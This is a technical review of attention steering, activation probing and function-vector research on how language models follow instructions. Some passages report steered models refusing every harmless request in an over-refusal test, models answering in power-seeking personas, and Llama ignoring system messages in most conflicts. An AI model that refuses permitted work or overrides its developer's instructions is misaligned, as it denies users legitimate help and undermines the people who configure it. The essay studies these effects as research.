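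Here $\beta$ is a rule's conclusion, $\mu$ is a constant that sets the scale, and $\varepsilon$ is a small error from attention to rules that don't apply. The boost makes each instruction rule count $e^B$ times as much as each of the others. It also increases $D$, which reduces the influence of all the other rules. Guardieiro and colleagues call the size of that increase the inflation factor:

$$\frac{D(B)}{D(0)}=\frac{n e^{B}+k}{n+k}.$$

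In this simplified model, the attention mass on the instruction before steering is $n/(n+k)$, so the inflation factor equals the denominator in the formula for $m'$.

Suppose two instruction rules and eight others apply, and $\mu$ is 10. Without a boost, $D$ is 10, every rule adds 1 to its conclusion, and both the brace and the birth year count as true. With a multiplier of 5, $D$ is 18 and the inflation factor is 1.8. A conflicting rule must then be at least 1.8 times as strong to erase a fact, which is the benefit that Guardieiro and colleagues prove. But the rule that supplies the birth year weakens by the same factor. It adds 10/18, or 0.56, which is too little for the year to count as true. A multiplier of 3 would be safe, since the rule would add 0.71. With a multiplier of 20, the rule adds 0.21 and the year counts as false, so the model would produce JSON without the answer.

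A constant boost can also weaken during a long reply, because each step adds another rule that competes with the instruction, so $k$ grows. With two instruction rules, 200 others and a multiplier of 5, the inflation factor is only 1.04. If $\mu$ is still 10, even an instruction rule adds just 0.24, and the model stops following it. SpotLight's bias, by contrast, would grow as the instruction lost attention.

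The results depend on strong assumptions. All rules that apply get exactly the same attention score, and all others score at least $\lambda$ lower. Each rule that applies adds its conclusion to the state unchanged. The bias $B$ has to be smaller than $\lambda$, so that an instruction rule that doesn't apply still scores lower than the rules that do. The rules must also have a simple if–then form, which Guardieiro and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

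The condition on $B$ is a reason to skip head selection. Where the instruction isn't relevant, it still gets very little attention after a moderate boost, so the boost does little harm there and profiling the heads to avoid it is unnecessary. In the first row of the table, for example, InstABoost raises a mass of 0.001 only to 0.005. SpotLight, however, increases its bias past $\lambda$ whenever reaching the target requires it, so an instruction that doesn't apply still gets about 9% of the head's attention.

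However, the theory has a single attention operation at each step and no separate heads. It can suggest that boosting everywhere is safe at moderate strength, but it can't show whether boosting 50 well-chosen heads would work better. Real heads also don't divide neatly into those where the instruction applies and those where it doesn't. If a head puts 0.30 of its attention on the instruction, a multiplier of 5 cuts its attention to everything else from 0.70 to 0.32, and some of the lost attention may have been on the biography.

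Guardieiro and colleagues also prove that a high target in SpotLight can stop the rest of the prompt from adding any new facts. Their bound implies that this risk begins at a target of 0.47 in the example with two instruction rules and eight others. The proof assumes that SpotLight raises attention to the instruction all the way to the target. SpotLight's actual formula always stops a little short, so the risk is real but begins at a higher target, 0.70 in this example.

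### Results on Llama 3 8B

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B Instruct, with the instruction placed before the user's question. In the persona tasks, the instruction was to answer as if seeking power or wealth. In the emotion tasks, it was to express one of six emotions, such as anger or joy, in reply to 50 ordinary questions, and a classifier checked whether each reply did so. In the question-answering tasks, it was to answer correctly or truthfully, and in the toxicity task, to continue an abusive text politely. The table gives the share of successful replies. For activation steering, it shows the best method for each type of task.

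| | Persona | Emotion | Question answering | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.160 | 0.043 | 0.590 | 0.050 |
| Instruction only | 0.860 | 0.693 | 0.625 | 0.640 |
| Best activation steering | 0.585 | 0.527 | 0.590 | 0.480 |
| PASTA | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.560 | 0.580 |
| SpotLight | 0.790 | 0.927 | 0.580 | 0.580 |
| InstABoost | 0.925 | 0.880 | 0.625 | 0.620 |

The 95% margins of error for the three attention methods are 3 to 7 percentage points in the first three columns and 9 points for toxicity. InstABoost's lead over SpotLight on the persona tasks is fairly clear, but its lead over PASTA there could be due to chance. The differences between attention methods on question answering and toxicity are too small to interpret. Guardieiro and colleagues write that InstABoost never performs worse than the instruction alone. It scored 2 points lower on toxicity, but that difference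 is well within the margin of error.

InstABoost steers every head and did no clear damage on any of these types of task. So steering every head isn't harmful in itself, at least at the multipliers of 1 to 20 that Guardieiro and colleagues considered.

The comparison is less informative about which method is best, because Guardieiro and colleagues chose the settings for their rivals' methods as well as their own and didn't tune them all equally. They picked the strength with the highest success rate on separate validation prompts, among those that kept average fluency at 1 or above on a scale from 0 to 2. For SpotLight they tried five targets between 0.1 and 0.3. For PASTA they kept $\alpha$ at 0.01 and used a fixed rule for selecting heads, with $k$ at 700, which is loose for a model with 1,024 heads. If they profiled on four tasks, as Zhang and colleagues did, the top 700 heads for each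 task would have about 224 in common even if the rankings were unrelated. That is well above the 50 to 150 heads that Zhang and colleagues recommend.

The methods rank differently on Gemma 7B, an instruction-tuned model from Google. Averaged over the six emotions, success rises from 0.89 with the instruction alone to 0.93 with SpotLight, 0.96 with PASTA and 0.99 with InstABoost. On the persona tasks, the averages in the same order are 0.46, 0.55, 0.54 and 0.60. When the model answered freely, InstABoost raised success from 0.38 to 0.84 for the wealth-seeking persona but barely changed it for the power-seeking persona, at 0.34 compared with 0.36 for the instruction alone. PASTA reached 0.58 on the power-seeking persona.

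### Too much attention to the instruction

A reply can follow the instruction and still be useless, so Guardieiro and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rate each reply from 0 to 2 for fluency and, separately, for relevance (whether it tries to answer the question). Averaged over the six emotions on Llama 3 8B, fluency was 1.76 with the instruction alone, 1.81 with PASTA, 1.74 with InstABoost and 1.42 with SpotLight. SpotLight's fluency was only 1.04 on sadness and 1.16 on anger. The tuning may partly explain these low scores, because it selected the most successful setting that kept fluency above 1, regardless of relevance.

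Relevance fell steeply as SpotLight's target increased, but only slightly as InstABoost's multiplier increased. One test paired a request to define art with an instruction to sound sad. At a target of 0.2, SpotLight's reply was sad and about art. At 0.4, the reply was a statement of sadness that never mentioned art, and it scored 0 for relevance. InstABoost still scored 2 with a multiplier of 19.

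SpotLight gives the instruction less attention than InstABoost at some heads and more at others, so the difference can't simply be that SpotLight gives it more everywhere. At a head with an attention mass of 0.05 on the instruction, SpotLight with a target of 0.4 raises the mass to 0.30, while InstABoost with a multiplier of 19 raises it to 0.50. At a head with a mass of only 0.001, SpotLight raises it to 0.29 and InstABoost to 0.02. If some of these low-mass heads normally attend to the question, SpotLight diverts more than a quarter of their attention, which could explain why the reply strays from the question. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. A simple test would be to apply SpotLight only to heads that start above a mass of, say, 0.01.

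Venkateswaran and Contractor also found that the right strength depends on the task. IFEval scores stayed fairly stable as the target changed. They then told models to refuse harmful requests and tested them on a mix of harmful requests and harmless ones that resembled them. Higher targets produced more correct refusals, but also more refusals of harmless requests. PASTA did worse in this test, and Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmless request when steered with it. PASTA was steering only 75 heads, so a strong intervention can overemphasise an instruction without steering most of the model's heads.

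How much information a head loses also depends on where its attention was before steering. Many heads put a large share on an attention sink, a token (often the first in the prompt) that collects attention when little else is relevant to the head. *Inherited Heads* (2026) reports an experiment on Ultravox, a language model that accepts speech. When researchers biased 100 heads towards one segment of a recording, 41% of the attention that the segment gained came from the sink, 42% from prompt tokens and 17% from the other segments. Taking attention from a sink may remove little information, so the calculation above probably overstates the damage, because it treats everything outside the instruction as useful.

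### Whether strength explains the conflict

A difference in steering strength could plausibly explain why steering every head hurt in one experiment and helped in the other. PASTA multiplied the instruction's weight by 100, while multipliers of up to 20 at every head did no clear harm to Llama 3 8B.

Zhang and colleagues never tried a milder $\alpha$ at every head, so they left the question open. They found that performance hardly depended on $\alpha$ at the selected heads, although they warn against setting it to zero, which would remove the rest of the prompt from those heads. When they varied the number of heads, they kept $\alpha$ at 0.01. A selected set might tolerate strong steering because the other heads continue to read the biography, and no unsteered heads remain to do this when PASTA steers them all.

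Other differences could have produced the same conflict. LLaMA-7B is a base model, while the models in the SpotLight and InstABoost experiments were trained to follow instructions and may cope better with extra attention to them. PASTA's JSON task requires the model to find an occupation in a biography, so losing track of the text hurts its performance, whereas many IFEval prompts ask for a piece of writing and contain little text to look up. The instruction came last in PASTA's main JSON prompt and first in Guardieiro and colleagues' prompts, where steering also changes how the model reads the question.

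Strength also doesn't fully explain the results of the sweeps, because where the intervention happens still matters when it is weak. SpotLight is mild compared with PASTA, yet steering a single layer with it often gave lower scores than no steering.

An experiment that varied both heads and strength could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could steer one instruction-tuned model and one base model at multipliers of 2, 5, 20 and 100. At each strength, they would compare steering all the heads, 50 profiled heads, and several random sets of 50 from the same layers. They would score the format and content of the replies separately, on tasks that do and don't depend on a long text. They would also need to repeat the profiling at each strength, because a head that helps at a multiplier of 100 may not be the best choice at 5.

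If strength explains the conflict, steering every head should work better than steering only the selected heads at low strength, and worse at high strength. If the choice of heads matters more, steering the selected heads should work better at every strength. A result that held in the instruction-tuned model but not in the base model would suggest that training explains the conflict instead.

*Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) gives models an image and a text that contradict each other, and steers which of the two they rely on. It varied the steering strength and then the number of heads, and found that control levelled off at 20 to 30 heads. Steering all of the more than 1,000 heads gave no further gain, while steering 30 random heads gave much weaker control, even when they came from the same layers as the selected ones. This supports selecting heads, but the paper didn't vary strength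 and number of heads together, and choosing between an image and a text isn't the same as following an instruction.

*Gaze Heads* (2026) tests five steering strengths at a fixed set of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images. The researchers added biases of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 to the heads' attention scores for one panel of a six-panel comic strip, then checked whether the model described that panel. The effect changed sharply between biases of 1 and 10, which correspond to multipliers of about 2.7 and 22,000. PASTA's bias of 4.6 and the bias of 3.0 that corresponds to InstABoost's largest multiplier both fall between those two settings, so the experiment doesn't test the range that matters most here.

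*Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) steers about a quarter of the heads in each steered layer, to avoid disrupting unrelated attention. It steers the heads that already attend most to the relevant parts of the prompt, which are the ones SpotLight changes least.

V-Steer, a method from Zeng and colleagues, offers a way to find out why steering every head sometimes does harm. It scales the value vectors of chosen tokens without changing the attention weights. They tested it on prompts in which a system instruction, such as "answer in English", conflicts with a user's request. V-Steer strengthens the system instruction and weakens the user's request at heads where the user's text contributes more to the first token of the reply than the system instruction does. On one set of simple conflicts, it raised the share of Llama 3.1 8B's replies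 that obeyed the system instruction from 6.8% to 83.5%.

Boosting values, as V-Steer does, doesn't take attention away from other tokens. At a head with a mass of 0.05, multiplying the instruction's values by 5 raises its weight from 0.05 to 0.25 and leaves the other 0.95 unchanged. InstABoost, which boosts attention, gives 0.21 and 0.79 with the same multiplier. Both methods give the head's output the same direction, but V-Steer makes it longer by the inflation factor, 1.2. If steering every head fails because it crowds out the rest of the prompt, boosting values at every head should do less damage. Some crowding out would remain, because the normalisation between components shrinks everything in the stream when its total length grows. If the damage comes from making unsuitable heads write the instruction into the stream, boosting values should be about as harmful as boosting attention.

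## Reading instructions from a model's activations

Probes can test whether information about the instructions is present throughout the model, which Venkateswaran and Contractor's steering sweep could not do. A probe can be trained to identify which instruction a prompt contains, or to predict whether the model will obey it. Identifying the instruction is usually easy, because a word like "JSON" is in the prompt and the probe only needs some trace of it in later activations. Most probing studies on instruction following therefore try to predict whether the model will obey.

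### Training and testing a probe

Suppose a model has answered 1,000 prompts that ask for JSON and has obeyed some of them. Researchers choose a layer and a token position, such as layer 12 at the last token of the prompt, and record the residual stream $x$ there for every prompt. A linear probe turns each vector into a probability that the model will comply:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}.$$

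Training adjusts the vector $w$ and the number $b$ until the probabilities fit the known outcomes as well as possible. The model doesn't change. The researchers then train a new probe at the next layer or position. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Alain and Bengio used probes this way to trace how representations change from layer to layer.

With 32 layers and five positions, there are 160 probes to choose from, and the best score will be partly due to luck. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which predicts from the prompt whether a model will succeed, guards against this by running the final test only once, on the probe already selected. It also trains a probe on only the prompt's word count, to check how well length alone predicts success.

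Probes are often scored by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

The meaning of a probe's test score depends on which prompts the researchers leave out of training. If the prompts combine 100 writing tasks with five types of instruction, researchers can leave out some tasks to test whether the probe works on new tasks, or leave out a whole type of instruction to test whether it works on new types.

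### Predicting compliance before the reply

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) ran both tests in *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?* They combined 100 tasks with five of IFEval's instruction types, such as including or avoiding certain keywords, and used four open chat models of about 4 to 13 billion parameters. They probed early, middle and late layers at several token positions. The position just before the reply is the most interesting, because the model hasn't written any of the reply yet and the probe can't rely on its text.

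On new tasks, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88, depending on the model. They didn't transfer to new types of instruction, even when Heo and colleagues increased the number of types to 23.

The probes may have learned little more than which types of instruction the model often fails to follow. If a model follows one type 90% of the time and another 30%, a predictor given only the type has an AUROC of 0.81. Such a predictor would work on new tasks and fail on new types, just as the probes did. Based on the success rates that Heo and colleagues report for each type, it would score about 0.79 to 0.91 on their data, 0.02 to 0.05 above the probe in every model. This comparison assumes that they trained each probe on all the types together, as their description suggests.

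Two other results suggest that the direction contains more than the type of request. Moving activations along it made the models follow more instructions than random changes did, without making the replies worse. The direction also seemed to track the prompt's phrasing more than the difficulty of the task or instruction, and phrasing can change while the type of request stays the same. A companion paper, *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo et al., 2025), found that internal states helped somewhat to estimate whether a reply had followed its instructions, but not enough in more complex cases.

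### One shared signal or several

Heo and colleagues called their direction the instruction-following dimension, a name that suggests a single signal for all instructions. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, looked for such a signal across nine tasks, including word counts, JSON, sentiment and formality. They trained probes to predict whether a response satisfied its prompt, with a specialist probe for each task and a general probe for all nine. They did this in three instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

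In Llama 3.1 8B, the general probe's accuracy averaged 0.72 over all layers and positions, and the nine specialist probes averaged 0.76. The gap was 7 or 8 points in the two smaller models. Most specialist probes did poorly on other tasks, with exceptions such as Llama's topic probe, which scored 0.78 to 0.87 on sentiment and on avoiding a word. Probes detected character counts, word counts, JSON and avoiding a word with over 90% accuracy within the first layers, while accuracy on sentiment, topic and toxicity peaked in later layers.

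Rocchetti and Ferrara also removed from the activations the directions that one probe relied on and measured how much worse another probe performed. Removing the general probe's directions barely affected most specialist probes. They call this method causal ablation, but they didn't check whether the model's replies changed, so it only shows what the probes depend on.

Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models use several skills rather than a single compliance check, which fits the failure of Heo and colleagues' probes to transfer across instruction types. They also conclude that models monitor constraints while writing but don't plan for them beforehand, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Their probes scored about 0.5 before the response and 0.85 to 0.95 during it, but Rocchetti and Ferrara supplied the responses instead of having the models write them during the experiment. They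 made the incorrect examples by pairing a prompt with a correct response to a different request, such as a 20-word sentence for a prompt that asks for five words. Before the response begins, the activations depend only on the prompt, so they can't reveal which response will follow. The design therefore guaranteed a score near chance, so that score isn't evidence against Heo and colleagues' predictions.

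### When the system and the user disagree

Chat models receive a system message, usually from a developer, and messages from the user. Developers generally want the system message to take priority. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B contradictory instructions, such as a system message asking for at least ten sentences and a user message asking for fewer than five. In other prompts, both instructions were in the user message and a social cue favoured one of them: a CEO over an intern, the journal *Nature* over a personal blog, or a majority over a minority. A probe at the last token of the prompt predicted whether the reply would obey the favoured instruction, the other one or neither.

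The AUROC rose steeply in the early layers and levelled off around layer 10 of 32, staying between about 0.89 and 0.95. The signal appeared earlier and was stronger for system–user conflicts than for social cues. These figures are less impressive than they look, because Zeng pooled the three outcomes into one score and some outcomes were much more common than others. If the split were 70%, 20% and 10%, a probe that ignored the activations and always gave those three probabilities would score 0.80.

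Zeng then compared the probes' learned directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. At layer 12, the system–user direction had similarities of −0.02 to 0.03 with the three social directions, which had similarities of 0.10 to 0.13 with one another. Two random vectors with this many dimensions would typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so the social directions do overlap slightly.

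To see how the model settled the conflicts, Zeng added up the direct contributions of each instruction's tokens to the logit of the reply's first token. A conflict counted as detected if the two instructions pushed the logit in opposite directions. This happened in 25.6% of system–user prompts and 16.4% of majority–minority prompts. In those cases, the favoured instruction won 71.7% of the time when a majority backed it and 10.9% of the time when it came from the system message.

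"Detected" is a strong word for this, since the sums leave out every indirect effect. Zeng also divides each contribution by the total of the two, so the larger contribution gets the smaller share whenever the total is negative. The contrast between the cues does match Llama's behaviour, since it obeys majorities far more often than system messages.

### A vector that missed its target

Zeng tried to use that contrast to make the model obey the system message again. The steering vector was the average layer-12 activation on majority–minority prompts minus the average on system–user prompts. Adding it changed which instructions the model followed, but without regard to who had given them.

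In one test, the system message asked for the word "like" at least ten times and the user asked for it fewer than two times. The reply used it 4 times at a steering strength of 2 and 20 times at a strength of 8. When the two requests were swapped, the reply at a strength of 8 used the word 339 times, following the user's request and violating the system message. In a test on word counts, stronger steering shortened the replies whether the system message or the user had asked for a short one.

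Zeng concludes that the vector amplifies instruction following in general. That may be right, but the evidence comes from a handful of prompts with conflicting instructions, where almost any large change in length or repetition will satisfy one of the instructions. The reply with 339 uses was a single phrase repeated. A random vector of the same length also shortened replies in one of the word-count tests. Steering on ordinary IFEval prompts, which don't contain conflicting instructions, would better test whether the vector increases compliance.

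The vector may have missed its target because the two sets of prompts differ in more than which side wins. The majority–minority prompts also put both instructions in the user message and mention things like surveys of professionals, so the difference between the averages includes those features too.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) got better results on the same model in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, and a program can check which one the model followed. Llama 3.1 8B obeyed the system message in only 10% of conflicts, yet their best probe predicted which instruction it would follow with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes) of 0.97.

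A classifier reached 0.80 without activations, using only which pair of instructions was in conflict, how each was phrased and which was in the system message. Balp-Straffon and colleagues treat the 17-point difference as what the activations add. The activations may add less than that, because the classifier adds up the effects of these features separately and so can't learn that a model tends to answer in English rather than Spanish whichever message asks for English. A baseline with a term for each combination of pair and position would be harder to beat.

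Their probes also transferred poorly between categories of instruction. In Qwen2.5 7B, probes trained on one category averaged 0.68 on that category and 0.50, which is chance, on the others. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the averages were 0.65 and 0.56.

They also trained three kinds of linear probe on the same outcomes in Llama. All three separated system wins from user wins, but the average similarities between their directions were 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30. Probes with nearly perpendicular directions can therefore detect the same outcome from the same prompts, which weakens Zeng's inference that system–user and social conflicts occupy separate subspaces. The comparison isn't exact, because Zeng used one kind of probe throughout. Retraining that probe on different halves of the same data would show how similar two directions are when the signal is identical.

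Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested steering on four of the conflicts. Without steering, 13.2% of coherent replies followed the system message. Steering with the direction that best separated the outcomes raised this to only 15.6%. Adding the average of four probes, one trained on each conflict, at layer 12 raised it to 53.0%.

Even this vector didn't purely represent the system's authority. It worked in both directions for list styles and opening words. With JSON and plain English, it worked when the system message asked for plain English but hardly ever when the message asked for JSON, so it may have mostly pushed the model away from JSON. Its effect on verb tense was similarly one-sided. One steered reply avoided the past tense by switching to the future ("You will not be able to…"), and the checking program counted it as present.

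### Why success at many layers is weak evidence

Zeng's probes worked from layer 10 to the last layer, but this doesn't establish that more than 20 layers encode the decision. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so if a single head in layer 8 writes the decision, its contribution remains in the stream at every later layer. Probes could then succeed at all 25 layers from 8 to 32. They would fail only if later layers cancelled that contribution, obscured it with their own outputs or changed it into a form that a linear probe can't read.

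The layer where a probe's accuracy first rises is therefore more informative than the number of layers over which it stays high. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) measures how much each layer's activations change when only the system prompt changes. Its results call for the same caution, because a change made in an early layer can show up in every later one.

Probing only what a layer's attention heads or feed-forward network add, instead of the whole stream, keeps the probe from directly reading what earlier layers wrote. Zeng also did this and found little difference. However, each layer takes the stream as its input, so its output can repeat information from earlier layers. A more decisive experiment would delete layer 8's contribution, run the rest of the model and see whether the later probes still work. If they fail, the later layers had only inherited the decision. If they still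 work, something else can supply it, either in ordinary runs or only when layer 8's contribution is missing.

### Controls that help

A probe can also succeed by reading something that is only correlated with its target. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained a probe to tell deductive, inductive and abductive problems apart in Qwen3-14B, and it reached 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40. Each kind of problem came from its own dataset, so the probe might only have recognised the dataset. Sahoo and colleagues make the stronger claim that the separation comes entirely from format, because accuracy fell to chance when they removed format information. But that information included the dataset's name, which matches the type of reasoning exactly, so removing it almost guaranteed the fall.

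The cleaner solution is to vary only the instruction. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026), a study of models that control robots, uses 256 scenes and gives each one several instructions that name different objects. The image is identical across each scene's instructions, so a probe that finds the right object must be using the instruction. The equivalent for a chat model is to keep the biography and the question the same and change "Answer in JSON" to "Answer in prose".

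Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. In a version for instructions, researchers would assign each of the 100 writing tasks an arbitrary label, A or B, then train the probe on some prompts from every task and test it on others. If the probe scores 90% on the arbitrary labels and 95% on the real ones, most of its success could come from recognising tasks.

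Shuffling the labels of individual prompts is a weaker check, because memorising the training prompts then doesn't help with new ones. Balp-Straffon and colleagues' probes fell to 0.49–0.50 with shuffled labels. This rules out a leak between training and test data, but a probe that had learned only which pair of instructions was in conflict would also pass.

Researchers still need an intervention to show that the model uses what the probe reads, ideally with random vectors of the same size for comparison, as Heo and colleagues and Zeng used. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) combined reading with intervention in the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models of the open OLMo 2 family. Its tasks, such as giving an adjective's antonym or saying whether an animal can fly, had stated instructions and short answers. The researchers found that the residual stream at the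 instruction's last token identified the task. They then copied that activation, at one layer or at two layers together, into a prompt where a filler token replaced the instruction.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that patching two layers together improved the rank of the right answer by more than the two separate improvements added together. Their rank measure can exaggerate this effect, since it changes far more when the answer moves from tenth place to first than from hundredth to tenth, but they found the same pattern in the logits. A likely reason is that attention copies the instruction to later tokens over a range of layers. A patch at layer 7 misses whatever would have been copied at layers 3 to 6. After a patch at layer 3, the model computes the filler token's later activations without the rest of the instruction to attend to. A probe can thus read the task at either layer, even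 though patching either layer alone has little effect.

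## Tracing which heads carry a task

Bigoulaeva and colleagues patched the whole residual stream at one position, which doesn't show which heads wrote the task there. Todd, Li and colleagues tested heads one at a time in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). They found small sets of heads whose outputs, when added to an unrelated prompt, make a model perform a task it had learned from demonstrations. When other researchers repeated the search with written instructions instead of demonstrations, they found mostly different heads.

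### Building a function vector

Take the task of giving a word's opposite. A prompt might read "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:", and the model should continue with "bad". Todd and colleagues start with a set $P_t$ of prompts for task $t$ that the model answers correctly. At the last token of each prompt they record what every head adds to the residual stream, and they average this over the prompts. For head $j$ in layer $\ell$, the average is

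$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}=\frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p\in P_t}a_{\ell j}(p).$$

Averaging cancels much of what belongs to a single query, such as "good", and keeps what the prompts have in common, including the task.

They then shuffle the answers among the demonstrations. The new prompt $\tilde p$ might read "hot: slow, fast: cold, good:", which no longer demonstrates opposites. They run the model on it, replace one head's output with that head's average from the correct prompts, and measure the change in the probability of the right answer $y$. This is the head's causal indirect effect:

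$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j})=f(\tilde p\mid a_{\ell j}:=\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y]-f(\tilde p)[y].$$

If "bad" has a probability of 0.10 after the shuffled prompt and 0.13 with the replacement, the effect is 0.03. Todd and colleagues average each head's effect over prompts and tasks and put the heads with the highest averages in a set $\mathcal A$. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of those heads' average outputs:

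$$v_t=\sum_{(\ell,j)\in\mathcal A}\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}.$$

The set of heads is the same for every task, but their average outputs differ between tasks, so each task has its own vector. A vector is tested by adding it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

Todd and colleagues chose in advance to use about 2% of each model's heads: 10 of 448 in GPT-J, 20 of 1,024 in Llama 2 7B and 100 of 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word into French. It covers only queries that the model answers correctly after ten demonstrations, so it measures how much of that ability the vector restores.

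| Model | Shuffled demonstrations | Shuffled, with vector | Query alone | Query alone, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

On 34 further tasks, the vectors gave accuracies of 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B when the prompt contained only the query. They also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced the opposite of x 67.7% of the time with the antonym vector and 0.3% without it.

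Choosing heads matters a good deal. When Todd and colleagues added the average of GPT-J's whole residual stream instead, accuracy with the query alone was only 9.5%. The selected heads in GPT-J are mostly in the early-middle layers and attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations. Adding a vector in the late layers has much less effect, which suggests that the vector starts a calculation that later components carry out. A few heads might therefore transmit information about which task to do, while many other components perform the task.

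The causal indirect effect comes from a denoising test, so a high score doesn't show that the model needs the head. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested which heads are needed by ablating them in 12 models. They found that few-shot performance depends mainly on function-vector heads, especially in larger models. The rival explanation for in-context learning had been induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training.

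This kind of tracing also examines only one token position. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) repeated the extraction at other tokens of the prompt, choosing the heads and layer anew each time. Effective vectors tended to appear only at the colons immediately before an answer. For "Answer in JSON", a search at the last token could find the heads that deliver the instruction there, but not an earlier head that copied it to the biography's tokens.

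### The same search with written instructions

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues extended the method to written instructions in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* They kept 50 of Todd and colleagues' datasets and replaced the demonstrations with text such as "Map a country to its capital city", followed by the query. A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote about 200 short instructions and 200 longer ones for each task. For each model and task, they used the five instructions on which the model scored highest.

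An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so the researchers made three other kinds of uninformative prompt. The first is a string of random tokens, each about as probable under the model as the matching token of the real instruction. The second is a Wikipedia extract of similar length and probability, such as "In normal gas exchange". The third is an instruction for a different task, such as "Provide the plural version" in place of a request for an opposite.

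Random tokens and Wikipedia text contain no instructions, so a head can score well against these baselines just by signalling that there is a task. To score well against an instruction for another task, a head has to signal which task it is. Davidson and colleagues found that the top heads didn't differ greatly between the three baselines, although one baseline's results differed more from those of the other two. They averaged the scores over all three.

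They then built vectors from the 20 highest-scoring heads, as Todd and colleagues had for Llama 2 7B. In the best models, adding an instruction vector to a bare query raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 85% with the written instructions in the prompt, so the vector restores much of their effect but not all. The vectors worked much better in post-trained models, which are further trained to follow instructions and give better replies, than in base models. Instruction vectors did badly on prompts with shuffled demonstrations, where vectors built from demonstrations work well.

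In most models, adding both the instruction vector and the demonstration vector worked better than adding either one alone. Davidson and colleagues take this as evidence that the two carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain comes from a stronger intervention.

The two searches selected mostly different heads. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for demonstrations had 7 in common in Llama 3.2 3B and 4 in Llama 3.1 8B, both before and after post-training. The instruction-only heads were on average several layers deeper than the demonstration-only heads in the base models, but they shifted to almost the same depth in the post-trained models.

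Four shared heads out of 20 is few, but it's far more than chance would give. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share

$$\frac{20\times 20}{1024}\approx 0.4$$

heads on average, and would share four or more about once in 2,400 tries. In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 672 heads, the average would be 0.6. A stricter comparison would allow for the fact that both kinds of head cluster in some layers. If both sets came at random from the same 11 layers of the 8B model, they would share 1.1 heads on average. Four would still be more than expected, but much less remarkable.

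The quality of a model's instruction vectors may not show how well the model follows instructions. Davidson and colleagues compared four versions of OLMo 2 7B from successive stages of its training. The vectors improved after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies, and again after preference tuning, in which it learns from comparisons between replies. The final reinforcement learning stage changed them little. But with written instructions, the base model scored 82.4% on these tasks and the final model scored 83.6%. The base model was following the instructions almost as well, by some route that a vector from 20 heads captured less fully.

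In three base models, including OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, instruction vectors from the post-trained versions raised accuracy nearly to the post-trained level. In the small Llama 3.2 base models, they had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy. So at least some base models can act on a good instruction vector, even where the procedure doesn't extract one from them.

### Are instructions more diffuse?

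The top instruction heads have lower causal scores than the top demonstration heads, so Davidson and colleagues conclude that models represent written instructions more diffusely than demonstrations. The first three columns of numbers below show the average score of the top demonstration heads divided by that of the top instruction heads. The last column shows the ratio for the top 10 heads divided by the ratio for the top 100.

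| Model | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 100 | Top 10 ÷ top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.4 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 4.7 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Low scores for the top heads don't by themselves show that a task is spread across many heads. If every head's score halved, each head would still account for the same share of the total.

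The size of the scores also depends on the baseline prompt. Shuffled demonstrations still show what kind of answer to give, so the right answer may start out more probable than it does after an irrelevant sentence. If a head raises the right answer's logit by 0.1, the answer's probability rises by about 0.016 from a start of 0.20, but by only 0.005 from a start of 0.05. The same contribution would look about three times as large with demonstrations. Davidson and colleagues don't report the starting probabilities, but some distortion of this kind is likely, because Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's accuracy is 18% with shuffled demonstrations and 8% with the query alone.

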